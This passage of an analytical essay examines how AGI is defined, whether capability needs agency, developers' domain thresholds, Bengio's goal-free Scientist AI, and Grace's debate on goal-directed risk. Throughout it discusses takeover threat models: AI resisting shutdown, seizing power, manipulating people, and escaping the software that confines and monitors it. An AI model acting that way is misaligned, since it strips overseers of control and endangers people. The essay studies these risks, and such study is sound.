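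- Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, and a thermostat doesn't.
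- Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails here, because it models only the Go board.

Carlsmith uses "APS system" for a system with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In 2021 he estimated about a 65% chance that building one would be possible and affordable before 2070.

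He avoids the usual terms partly because he wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be "worth taking seriously" as a threat to humanity as a whole, and he thinks a system could meet this condition without being human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. He adds later that "even specialized APS systems can be very dangerous". One good at hacking could copy itself onto computers around the world, one good at science could design a new virus, and one good at manipulation could swing an election. He writes that this is "part of why I focused on 'advanced capabilities'" rather than on AGI or superintelligence.

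He also finds "AGI" ambiguous. Some people use it for human-level AI, others use it for a human-like ability to learn, and sometimes, he says, it just means "you know, the big AI thing; *real* AI; the special sauce". He also complains that the contrast with narrow AI "too easily runs together" learning tasks and performing them.

Carlsmith's definition also makes it less important whether a single system is general. An APS system can consist of many smaller systems that work together, as long as the whole can almost fully automate the tasks in question. Dividing the work among narrow programs therefore doesn't exclude a system from the definition.

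His replacement still requires some breadth. To have strategic awareness, a system needs models that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to show what power would bring. To predict what would happen if it resisted being turned off, it would need to know something about computers, electricity and the people with access to the switch. An APS system can therefore be narrow in what it does well, but it needs fairly wide knowledge. This is close to the bare minimum of general intelligence in the LessWrong post.

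*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares Carlsmith's properties with its own premises, which are weaker. They require only that some systems will know that they are AI and be able to tell training from real use. That takes much less knowledge of the world than a theory of power does.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his standard is rough. The abilities that give power change as society and technology change, and he deliberately included some systems that might not be very threatening. He wrote that he had "yet to hear a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient". Among the more precise thresholds, he prefers the one AI Impacts uses for HLMI, which covers every task and is one of the broadest definitions available, but he doesn't think the danger requires it.

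### Doing without the human yardstick

Carlsmith still compares machines with the best humans, but one can take the argument further and drop that comparison too. A machine's failure to match people at some task is reassuring only if the machine would need that ability to do harm. For example, an AI's inability to write a moving poem is not reassuring if it doesn't need that skill to attack power stations.

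Machines can also make up for a missing ability with a different one. Deep Blue probably judged positions worse than any grandmaster, but its search compensated. Go programs later beat the best human players even though they misjudged certain large groups of stones. Before anyone found this weakness, most people would have assumed that a player had to judge such groups well to reach the top. But the case also gives some support to the view that breadth matters, since intermediate players who knew about the weakness could beat the programs.

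An AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree without matching people at every part of the job. Suppose an AI does 90% of the work in a research project ten times as fast as people, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 19, with 9 days of AI work and 10 of human work, so research would go about five times as fast. One of OpenAI's indicators that AI has reached the "Critical" level of self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In this simple model, an AI could reach that speed even if it couldn't do the remaining 10% of the work. The human work would still limit the speedup, because the project would take at least 10 days however fast the AI was.

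Human-level ability might also be too little to have large effects. A system that matches one researcher in ability, speed and running cost adds only one researcher. The large effects people expect from human-level AI come from running thousands of copies cheaply or much faster than a person can think. A threshold based on ability alone therefore leaves out the cost and speed that make such a system important.

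Some possible harms don't require a high level of ability either. Automated systems already influence what people read, how they travel and whom they date. Developers can easily measure users' screen time and may train the systems to increase it, even if users become unhappier. If society came to depend on such systems everywhere, changing course might be very hard. None of the systems would need to be general or to outperform the best humans at anything that gives power. The harm would come from widespread reliance on them, which the first premise leaves out. It is harder to see how this would cause a sudden disaster, but gradual harm could still be bad.

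### What breadth adds

The fact that nobody fears calculators, route planners or chess programs, however superhuman they are, is weak evidence that generality matters for risk, though people who hold that view usually begin with it. These programs are narrow, but they also work in harmless domains, and the virus designer shows that a narrow program can be dangerous. For a better argument, people need to show that breadth makes a dangerous ability more dangerous, or that developers can't produce the dangerous ability without breadth.

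Breadth probably makes a system more dangerous if people are trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with AI systems that work against the people trying to contain them. Suppose a system that is good only at hacking takes control of a bank's computers. The bank can disconnect them, go back to paper for a week and call the police. Hacking skill wouldn't be enough for the system to keep control, because it would also have to deal with electricians, judges and journalists.

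A reader of the 2014 post argued that a narrow system can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. Suppose a narrow system has one method with a 30% chance of success, and a general system has five with a 10% chance each. If the general system can try all five and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But the first failure would probably alert people. If they then shut the system down, its chance of success is only 10%, which makes it less dangerous than the narrow one. Breadth helps most if a system can keep operating after a failure, or can predict which of its methods is likely to work.

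This advantage matters less for harms that need no further action once they begin. Someone who releases a virus doesn't have to keep outwitting the health authorities, because the virus spreads by itself. And if a person uses a narrow system as a weapon, the person can respond to the police, so the system doesn't have to. The argument from countermeasures is therefore much stronger for an AI that seizes power on its own than for one that helps a terrorist group.

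The other argument is that developers may need generality to produce the most powerful abilities. The online entry *General intelligence* illustrates why learning across domains is useful. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. If good research often combines ideas from distant fields in this way, a system confined to one field will miss some of the best ideas.

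Carlsmith also relies on a point from Ngo about training data. Developers can train a system directly on a task if they have plenty of examples or a good simulation. This works for driving, and it may achieve a lot even in medicine, law and mathematics. It works badly for the job of a chief executive, who has to choose a strategy, hire people and write speeches. Those decisions depend on the company, its rivals and the next few decades of politics. There is a limited number of chief executives to learn from, and current trial-and-error methods can need billions of steps to learn much simpler tasks.

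Ngo therefore expects developers to train systems on other tasks that have more data, until the systems can learn the job quickly. People are an example, because evolution never trained anyone to run a company or open up a new scientific field, yet some people do these things well. If Ngo is right, machines will become superhuman at strategy and original research only after they have become fairly general. Generality would then be a useful warning sign, even if the harm came from one particular skill.

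This is plausible, but machines might do research differently from people. A scientist needs good taste because she has time to pursue only a few ideas. A system that could run every promising experiment at once and sort through the results might manage with much poorer taste. It would be risky to assume that research will require people until a machine has all the abilities of a human researcher.

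Carlsmith sees commercial pressures towards both specialised and general systems. Specialised products are usually better at their one job, as a good torch is better than the one on a phone. A system that is good at cancer research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy would also be much safer than a general one and perhaps equally useful for curing cancer. But people carry phones instead of separate gadgets. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots each time the product changes, and one assistant who handles email, travel and appointments is easier to manage than three. Carlsmith adds that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up behaving like a general agent, so a company might build one without intending to.

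### What the developers measure

The companies that build the most capable models have had to choose what to test before releasing them. OpenAI's framework mentions AGI in its opening sentence, which describes the company's mission, but its thresholds all concern particular domains. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

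Anthropic also tests its Claude models domain by domain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The chemical and biological tests have two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a new weapon requires.

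| Developer and domain | Level | What the model has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time to a new generation of models to a fifth |
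| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | CB-1 | Help with making known weapons |
| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise needed for a new weapon |

None of these thresholds requires a system to be general, and most don't mention human-level ability. They depend on what someone could do with the model or what the model could do alone, which is close to what Carlsmith wanted.

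GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it got full marks on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found ways to take over a computer when the browser opened a file and to give an ordinary user account full control.

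These are OpenAI's own results, but they show a practical advantage of testing a single domain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI reached its conclusion within 25 days, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Whether Astra is an AGI is still disputed, and OpenAI couldn't have used the answer to decide which abilities to restrict.

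Anthropic's findings are also more specific than any verdict on AGI. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. So one model was over a threshold in one domain and under it in others, which a single label would hide. But domain tests have problems too. MCNAIR, reviewing the evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

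The models that have reached these levels are all general-purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the same model on images, web browsing and office work. This fits Ngo's expectation that developers will get powerful abilities by training broad systems. Finding a flaw in a browser takes programming, reading and planning, and Astra probably learned some of these skills from material unrelated to security.

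OpenAI's and Anthropic's results don't show that a narrow system couldn't have reached the same level of danger. Both apply their safety frameworks to their own leading models, which are general-purpose because that is what the companies sell. A university program that only designed proteins would not appear in the results, however dangerous it was. A fairer test would be to train a general model and a model limited to code and security with the same computing power, then compare their attacks. If the specialist did as well, breadth would not be the cause of the danger.

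Astra shows that breadth makes a dangerous ability harder to restrict. If a program only found software flaws, its owner could block access to it, and only security experts would notice. OpenAI sells Astra to people who want help with all sorts of work, and it warns them that the new safety checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. The checks may also interrupt long-running tasks.

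Abilities can also be dangerous in combination. According to the system card, OpenAI needed safeguards even for Astra's use inside the company because the model has strong cyber abilities and can act autonomously. A model with only one of these abilities is easier to supervise. According to the company's framework, a model with both could get around the software that confines and monitors it, and so undermine the controls on every other risk. Testing one domain at a time will miss such cases unless the testers have thought of the combination. The number of combinations to test grows quickly as systems become broader, since ten abilities already make 45 possible pairs.

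The testers also have to choose the domains. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of abilities that give power, but OpenAI left it out of its 2025 framework because it didn't fit the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, on meeting its legal duties in California and the European Union, does cover harmful manipulation, along with loss of control. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main framework, so its list of domains may change again.

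A mistake in the list of domains to test matters less for a narrow system, because anyone who examines a program that designs viruses knows what to test. A general model may be dangerous in a domain that nobody thought to include. That is a good reason to test general models more widely than narrow ones, even if the harm itself will come from a high level of ability in one or two domains.

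## Whether general ability requires agency

Carlsmith listed agentic planning separately from advanced capability, which makes sense only if a system can have one without the other. Many people doubt that a general system could be like that. When they insist that an AGI must be an agent, they may be making any of three claims:

- Meaning: agency is part of what "AGI" means, so a system without it doesn't qualify, whatever it can do.
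- Need: a system can't reach broad, human-level ability unless it pursues goals.
- Profit: people will turn capable systems into agents because agents are worth more.

Someone can accept one of the following claims and reject the others: that AGI includes agency by definition, that developers cannot build it without agency, and that companies will sell it as an agent. An engineer might define AGI without agency and believe that developers could build a version that only answers questions, but still expect every company to sell it as an agent within a year.

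### Agency in the definitions

Agency became part of the term in several ways. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition included autonomous self-control. Legg and Hutter's formula, from the same year, measures intelligence by reward, so anything it is applied to counts as pursuing a goal. This follows from the mathematics more than from any discovery about intelligence. If someone awards a satellite navigation unit one point for every correct route, the unit counts as an agent earning reward, even though its behaviour has not changed.

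The best-known definition of AGI that requires autonomy is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform humans" sets the level of ability, "most economically valuable work" sets the breadth, and "highly autonomous" adds a further condition. A system that only answered questions wouldn't be an AGI under the charter, even if it gave doctors, engineers and lawyers better answers than any colleague could and surpassed people at the thinking in most jobs.

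The autonomy condition can refer to what a system is able to do on its own or to what it is allowed to do on its own. Under the second reading, a law requiring a doctor to approve every prescription could stop a system from counting as an AGI, even if the system itself hadn't changed. Morris and colleagues make a related complaint about the charter. They think "economically valuable work" implies that a system must be in use, and they would rather judge what it could do, because legal and social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.

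OpenAI hasn't always kept the condition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* states the same mission but explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition the adviser to doctors and lawyers could meet. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) also dropped the condition. It quoted the new charter's wording, then summarised the aim as making machines smarter than people.

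Other definitions never required agency. Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric score gives only one point out of 100 for planning and none for acting without supervision. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, by contrast, makes autonomy one of three parts of AGI, along with generality and intelligence.

*Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that "AGI" originally included agency and the capacity for self-improvement, and that pundits, economists and technologists later used the term more loosely because they assumed that AI would remain a technology. The claim about original usage is true of the 2007 book but much less true of Gubrud's 1997 paper, whose systems did not need goals of their own. The term's history therefore can't settle whether agency is part of its meaning.

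### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their definition of AGI and put it on a separate scale. The definition uses a grid to describe what a system can do, while the autonomy scale describes how people and the system divide the work.

| Level of autonomy | Division of work | Example | Ability likely to make it workable | Risks it brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
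| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
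| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to the AI as if to a person |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Scientific discovery with a protein-folding program | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | Personal assistants, which did not yet work in this way | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

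Morris and colleagues made the autonomy scale separate because ability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without determining it, and designers and users still choose which level to use. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will need to drive for lessons and driving tests, and some will drive for pleasure. Handing control back to a person may also be the safe choice when weather blinds the sensors. The owner of an AGI could similarly let it act alone in one setting and limit it to giving advice in another. Morris and colleagues conclude that "AGI is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the framework highly on this point because anyone judging a claim about AGI can tell exactly what part autonomy plays in it.

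Ability and autonomy still tend to rise together. Morris and colleagues think the upper levels may work well only if a system can learn when to ask for help and can model what people are thinking. Level 5 also assumes that the system will act as people intend without constant supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from ability more sharply, calling autonomy a design decision. It describes five versions of an imaginary agent, all with the same model, tools, surroundings and user request, ranging from one the user operates directly to one the user only observes.

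Neither scale measures agency. Morris and colleagues put the protein-folding program at level 4, where the AI leads, yet such a program takes a sequence from a biologist, predicts a shape and stops. The chess program plans many moves ahead to win but is only at level 3. The scales show that permission to act is separate from ability, but they leave open whether a system could become generally able without pursuing goals.

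### An adviser that never acts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised that possibility in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He thought its researchers had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

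In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would do most to achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. If a general system can work like this, it can plan as well as any agent without pursuing a goal, and the user can reject a bad plan after reading it.

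Yudkowsky answered the next month in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because its problem is small. Its programmers knew beforehand that drivers care about time and distance, and anyone can look at a route and see where it goes. A general planner asked for a cure for cancer would search through plans with an enormous number of consequences. It couldn't list every consequence, so it would need a good model of what people care about to select the ones the user would want to know. A plan might look excellent because its summary left out a disastrous consequence. Yudkowsky therefore thought that such a tool would need much of the same safety research as an agent.

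His reply makes a strong case about safety, but it doesn't support the claim that general ability requires agency. A planner can give a misleading summary without having any goal, just as a map that omits a cliff can get a walker killed. The reply does show that the line between advising and acting depends on the user. A manager who reads each recommendation and rejects a third of them is using a tool, but if she approves everything unread, the system makes the choices and the two together behave much like an agent.

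### Speed and learning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs. He gave an economic argument and one about learning.

The economic argument for letting a system act alone is that people are slow to check its decisions. Suppose a firm's system makes 1,000 decisions a day and an employee takes five minutes to check each one. The checks take about 83 hours a day, so the firm needs ten or eleven people to do them full time. A rival that lets its system act alone saves their wages and answers its customers sooner. In stock trading, an opportunity may vanish before a person has read the recommendation. This argument supports the claim about profit, but it gives no reason to think the checked system is less able than the unchecked one. It is also weak wherever a mistake costs far more than a check, as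 in the design of a bridge.

The argument about learning bears on whether general ability requires agency. An agent can choose what to look at next, which experiment to try and how to use its computing time, whereas a passive system learns from whatever data it happens to get. This can matter a lot, as in a game where a player must find a whole number from 1 to 1,024 by asking whether it is above some other number. A player who chooses the questions can halve the range each time and always find the number in 10 questions. If the questions come at random, the player needs about 1,500 on average to be certain, because the player must happen to get both the question about the number itself and the question about the number just below it.

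This is a large advantage, but it comes from choosing good questions, which a system might do without pursuing anything beyond the answer. A statistician can calculate in advance how much each question is likely to reveal. "Is it above 512?" yields one bit of information because both answers are equally likely, while "Is it above 1?" yields about 0.01 bits because the answer is almost certainly yes. A program could do this calculation, print the better question and stop. Branwen's argument does show that a system restricted to data that others happened to collect would be at a serious disadvantage.

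### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a way to get general ability without a general agent. Drexler thought that people picture AGI as a single mind because they are used to human minds. But AI comes from research and development, in which teams build systems for particular tasks. As developers automate more of that work, they can produce new systems faster, including systems that help to build others.

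He called the result comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and one such task is developing new services. If a hospital needs software to read an unfamiliar kind of scan, a development service produces it and another service tests it. The whole collection can eventually do anything that a general agent could do, and can learn to do new things. The hospital has the long-term goals, and no service has to pursue a goal that outlasts its task.

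Drexler's model separates learning from doing, which happen together in a person. A surgeon learns while she operates, but a translation service can keep translating while a different system uses records of its mistakes to train a replacement. In this model, AI can improve faster and faster without any system improving itself.

The collection would be general in that it covers a wide range of tasks, like the thousand specialised machines that together pass Nilsson's employment test. But those tasks have to be coordinated. Building a railway takes years, and someone has to notice that the tunnel is late and reschedule the track. If people do this, they lose some of the speed that Branwen described. If a service does it, that service is an agent in the courier's sense, which is the outcome Carlsmith warned of for well-coordinated specialised systems. Drexler's model therefore makes it possible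 to do without an agent, because people could approve each stage, but the project would take longer.

Developers have mostly trained broad models instead of the many separate systems Drexler envisioned, but a broad model can still provide bounded services. A customer who sends it a contract, gets a translation and closes the connection has used it the way Drexler described.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent proposal for general ability without agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program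 is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs by the evidence alone isn't, but it would have a preference if its developers weighted one kind of photograph twice as heavily as another.

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents can escape human control only if they have intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing one of these should prevent most disasters caused by loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

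The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is an average over every theory T:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves the theory's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. P(D | T) is how probable the theory makes the data that scientists have observed.

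Suppose there are only two theories about a new chemical. Under the first, which takes 20 bits to write down, the chemical is harmless. Under the second, which takes 22 bits, it has a 90% chance of exploding when heated. The shorter theory starts with four times the weight. If the observed data are twice as probable under the second theory, the ratio falls to two to one, giving the theories probabilities of two thirds and one third. A system that weighs both theories would report a 30% chance of an explosion if the chemical is heated, while one that used only the likelier theory would report no danger.

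Human writing is full of goals, lies and self-interest, and a system that learned to continue it might pick these up. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it is true. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not store a lasting goal. People could also ask it to predict an election on the assumption that nobody ever reads the prediction, which would remove any opportunity to influence the result.

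Bengio and colleagues answer the argument about learning by proposing that the system estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal about the competing theories, as in the guessing game, and that people run the most informative ones. They admit that a search for information can go wrong too, since a system might find ways to tamper with the source. They suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider.

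They accept that many human tasks require agency, and they don't claim that this design could do everything people do. They want to use it for research, for checking the actions of AI agents and for helping to build safer AI. It might do very well on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but it could not meet OpenAI's charter definition. In 2025 the design was mostly a plan. Researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody had shown that the methods would work at the scale of the leading language models.

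By July 2026 the group had added a formal argument about safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how closely they match the ideal probabilities, and prove under stated assumptions that at every step of training

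$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 50, the risk would be at most one in 20,000.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect a small R_shell. To bring about a complicated disaster, a predictor would have to call many separate dangerous steps safe. If it needed 40 errors in the same direction, and each error were as likely to go one way as the other, the chance would be about one in a trillion. The chance would be much higher if the errors were correlated, and the paper discusses ways this could weaken the result. C_bad should stay small because training rewards a predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, not for what happens after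 someone uses its answers.

No one has measured either number for a real system. The paper lists what a method for separating claims from facts would have to achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. It also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper makes progress on whether such a system would be safe, but whether it would be as capable as an agent depends on further assumptions that only a working system can test.

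Bengio and colleagues also discuss the worry that agents would outcompete a system without goals. They propose putting any necessary agency into ordinary program code, which people can read and which must query the predictor before acting. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement. If an agent proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates what the patch would do, and other controls verify the estimate. The complete system is then an agent, although the predictor, which holds most of the knowledge, is not one.

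### Adding the missing part

Some people think general ability and agency won't stay separate, because once a system can understand anything, agency either comes with the understanding or is trivial to add. *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* argues for both claims.

The first argument that general ability requires agency is that understanding is something people actively do. Someone who has just heard of the platypus may imagine it swimming, wonder how big it is, and notice that it seems odd for a furry animal to lay eggs. She then asks a question or changes her assumptions. She is testing and improving her picture of the animal for some purpose, so on this view a system that understands as people do already pursues a goal. It could also apply the same process to itself and its situation.

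But the post concedes that there are probably other ways to understand well enough, and that language models use concepts remarkably well without this process. The goal in the example is also very small. It ends when she is satisfied about the platypus, and it gives her no reason to stop anyone from turning her off. The 2026 design for Scientist AI includes such a step, in which one part proposes intermediate statements and the predictor judges their probability before answering. If the design works, a system could test its own understanding without keeping any goal after answering the question.

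The claim that agency is easy to add has stronger support. A short program can prompt a system for the next step toward a goal, carry out that step, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent this way, perhaps without meaning to. They propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but they don't think technical measures are enough without laws and treaties.

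A system that someone could easily turn into an agent isn't one yet. Making a system act is also much easier than making it act well. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Competence over long tasks depends on noticing errors and recovering from them, and running a system in a simple loop doesn't give it that ability.

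### AI agents since 2025

In early 2025 Bengio and colleagues observed that the leading AI companies were focused on building agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. They predicted that competition between companies and between countries would favour systems with more agency. By March 2026 agents such as OpenClaw were popular enough for Jensen Huang to cite them as evidence of AGI, and in September OpenAI needed special internal safeguards because GPT-6 Astra could act autonomously. These developments support the claim about profit. Developers deliberately added agency soon after they had models that made it useful, and customers wanted the resulting agents.

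People gave AI agents considerable freedom to act without waiting for the abilities that Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy would need. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands on a computer. It placed them at the third step of a six-step scale of autonomy, because they could carry out such subtasks alone but couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Being able to tell this is one of the main skills an agent needs to use its freedom safely.

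The claim that general ability requires agency is harder to judge, and the answer differs for breadth and level of ability. Language models got their breadth from predicting text, which involves no goal by Bengio and colleagues' definition. They could discuss law, write programs and translate before anyone made them into agents, so broad ability doesn't require agency, at least at a modest level.

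The evidence is mixed, because today's best models didn't learn from prediction alone. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people like or that turn out to be correct. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, improved at mathematics and programming this way. Training towards a goal may be necessary for such results, or it may only be the cheapest method that companies have found. A fair test would be to train a system like Scientist AI and a conventional model with the same computing power, then compare their answers to hard questions that need no action. If the two did equally well, this would show that knowledge and reasoning don't require agency, though running a railway or a company still would, because the task itself is to pursue a goal for years.

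Whether companies sell agents has no bearing on the claim about what "AGI" means. A company might offer a model on Monday that only answers questions, and on Tuesday sell the same model with a program that lets it act alone. If the model is good enough at most paid work, the system first counts as AGI on Tuesday under OpenAI's charter, while its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure stays the same.

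## What the association with agency does to the debate

Two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, if only one of them thinks an AGI must have agency. When someone uses both meanings in a single argument, readers can mistake evidence that a model is capable for evidence that it has goals.

Here is a short argument of that kind, with the meaning of the word marked in each premise:

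1. Developers will probably build AGI within ten years. (Here "AGI" means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as people.)
2. An AGI pursues its own goals and resists anyone who gets in its way. (Here "AGI" means a determined agent.)
3. So developers will probably build a system that resists anyone who gets in its way.

Defenders of the forecast cite exam results, mathematics scores and surveys of researchers, which are mostly evidence about competence. Defenders of the claim about resistance usually reason about what any determined agent would do. Even if both groups are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the competent systems in the forecast may not be agents.

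The argument could be repaired by adding the premise that a system with human-level competence will also pursue goals strongly enough to resist interference. Someone could defend that premise by arguing that general ability requires agency, or that companies will add agency because it is profitable. Including agency in the definition of AGI would not repair the argument. "AGI" would then have the same meaning throughout, but exam results would no longer be enough to support the forecast, because they don't show whether a system is an agent.

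The missing premise can make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that developers will build a system with human-level competence within ten years, and a 50% chance that such a system would have dangerous goals. The chance of a dangerous agent arriving this way is then 40%, but a person who doesn't notice the shift in meaning will put it at 80%.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

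The meaning of "goal-directed" can shift just as the meaning of "AGI" can, so replacing "AGI" with "goal-directed system" doesn't solve the problem. The usual case for existential risk, as Katja Grace sets it out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be disastrous for people, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future.

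Grace lists three reasons people give for expecting goal-directed systems. Such systems are useful to buyers, training may produce goals nobody intended, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have a reason to make them consistent. She doubts that these reasons all support the kind of goal-directedness that would make a system dangerous.

The dangerous kind of agency is utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever the system expects to score highest on a fixed scale of outcomes. For many such scales, almost anything in the world could help raise the score, so the system has a reason to control it. In one of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy them both, but they will still compete for energy if it is scarce.

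No physical system can do all the calculations this requires, so Grace calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and near the other is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. In between, she imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in the rules would push it to become a better maximiser.

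Buyers may well prefer systems like the household robot. Employers often want staff who follow rules predictably rather than advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage, companies have a reason not to build them. Grace adds that companies will probably still build systems with more agency than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

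Grace objects to the argument from consistency on the grounds that a system may try to correct its preferences and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. She isn't sure how common such failures would be. She also points out that a goal gives a system a reason to take over the world only if it reaches far into the future. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess equipment.

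In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that other writers have already answered some of Grace's objections and that the rest disappear if the argument for AI x-risk is put slightly differently. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever happens inside it. They accept that a system could be goal-directed in this sense without being dangerous, such as one that drives a car across town.

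Jenner and Treutlein worry about objectives that humanity has so far failed to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. A system that reliably achieved one would have to find methods that people haven't found, and they expect most of those methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make objectives harder. For example, if one party uses a powerful AI to place its election advertisements, the other party will want a system that can win against it.

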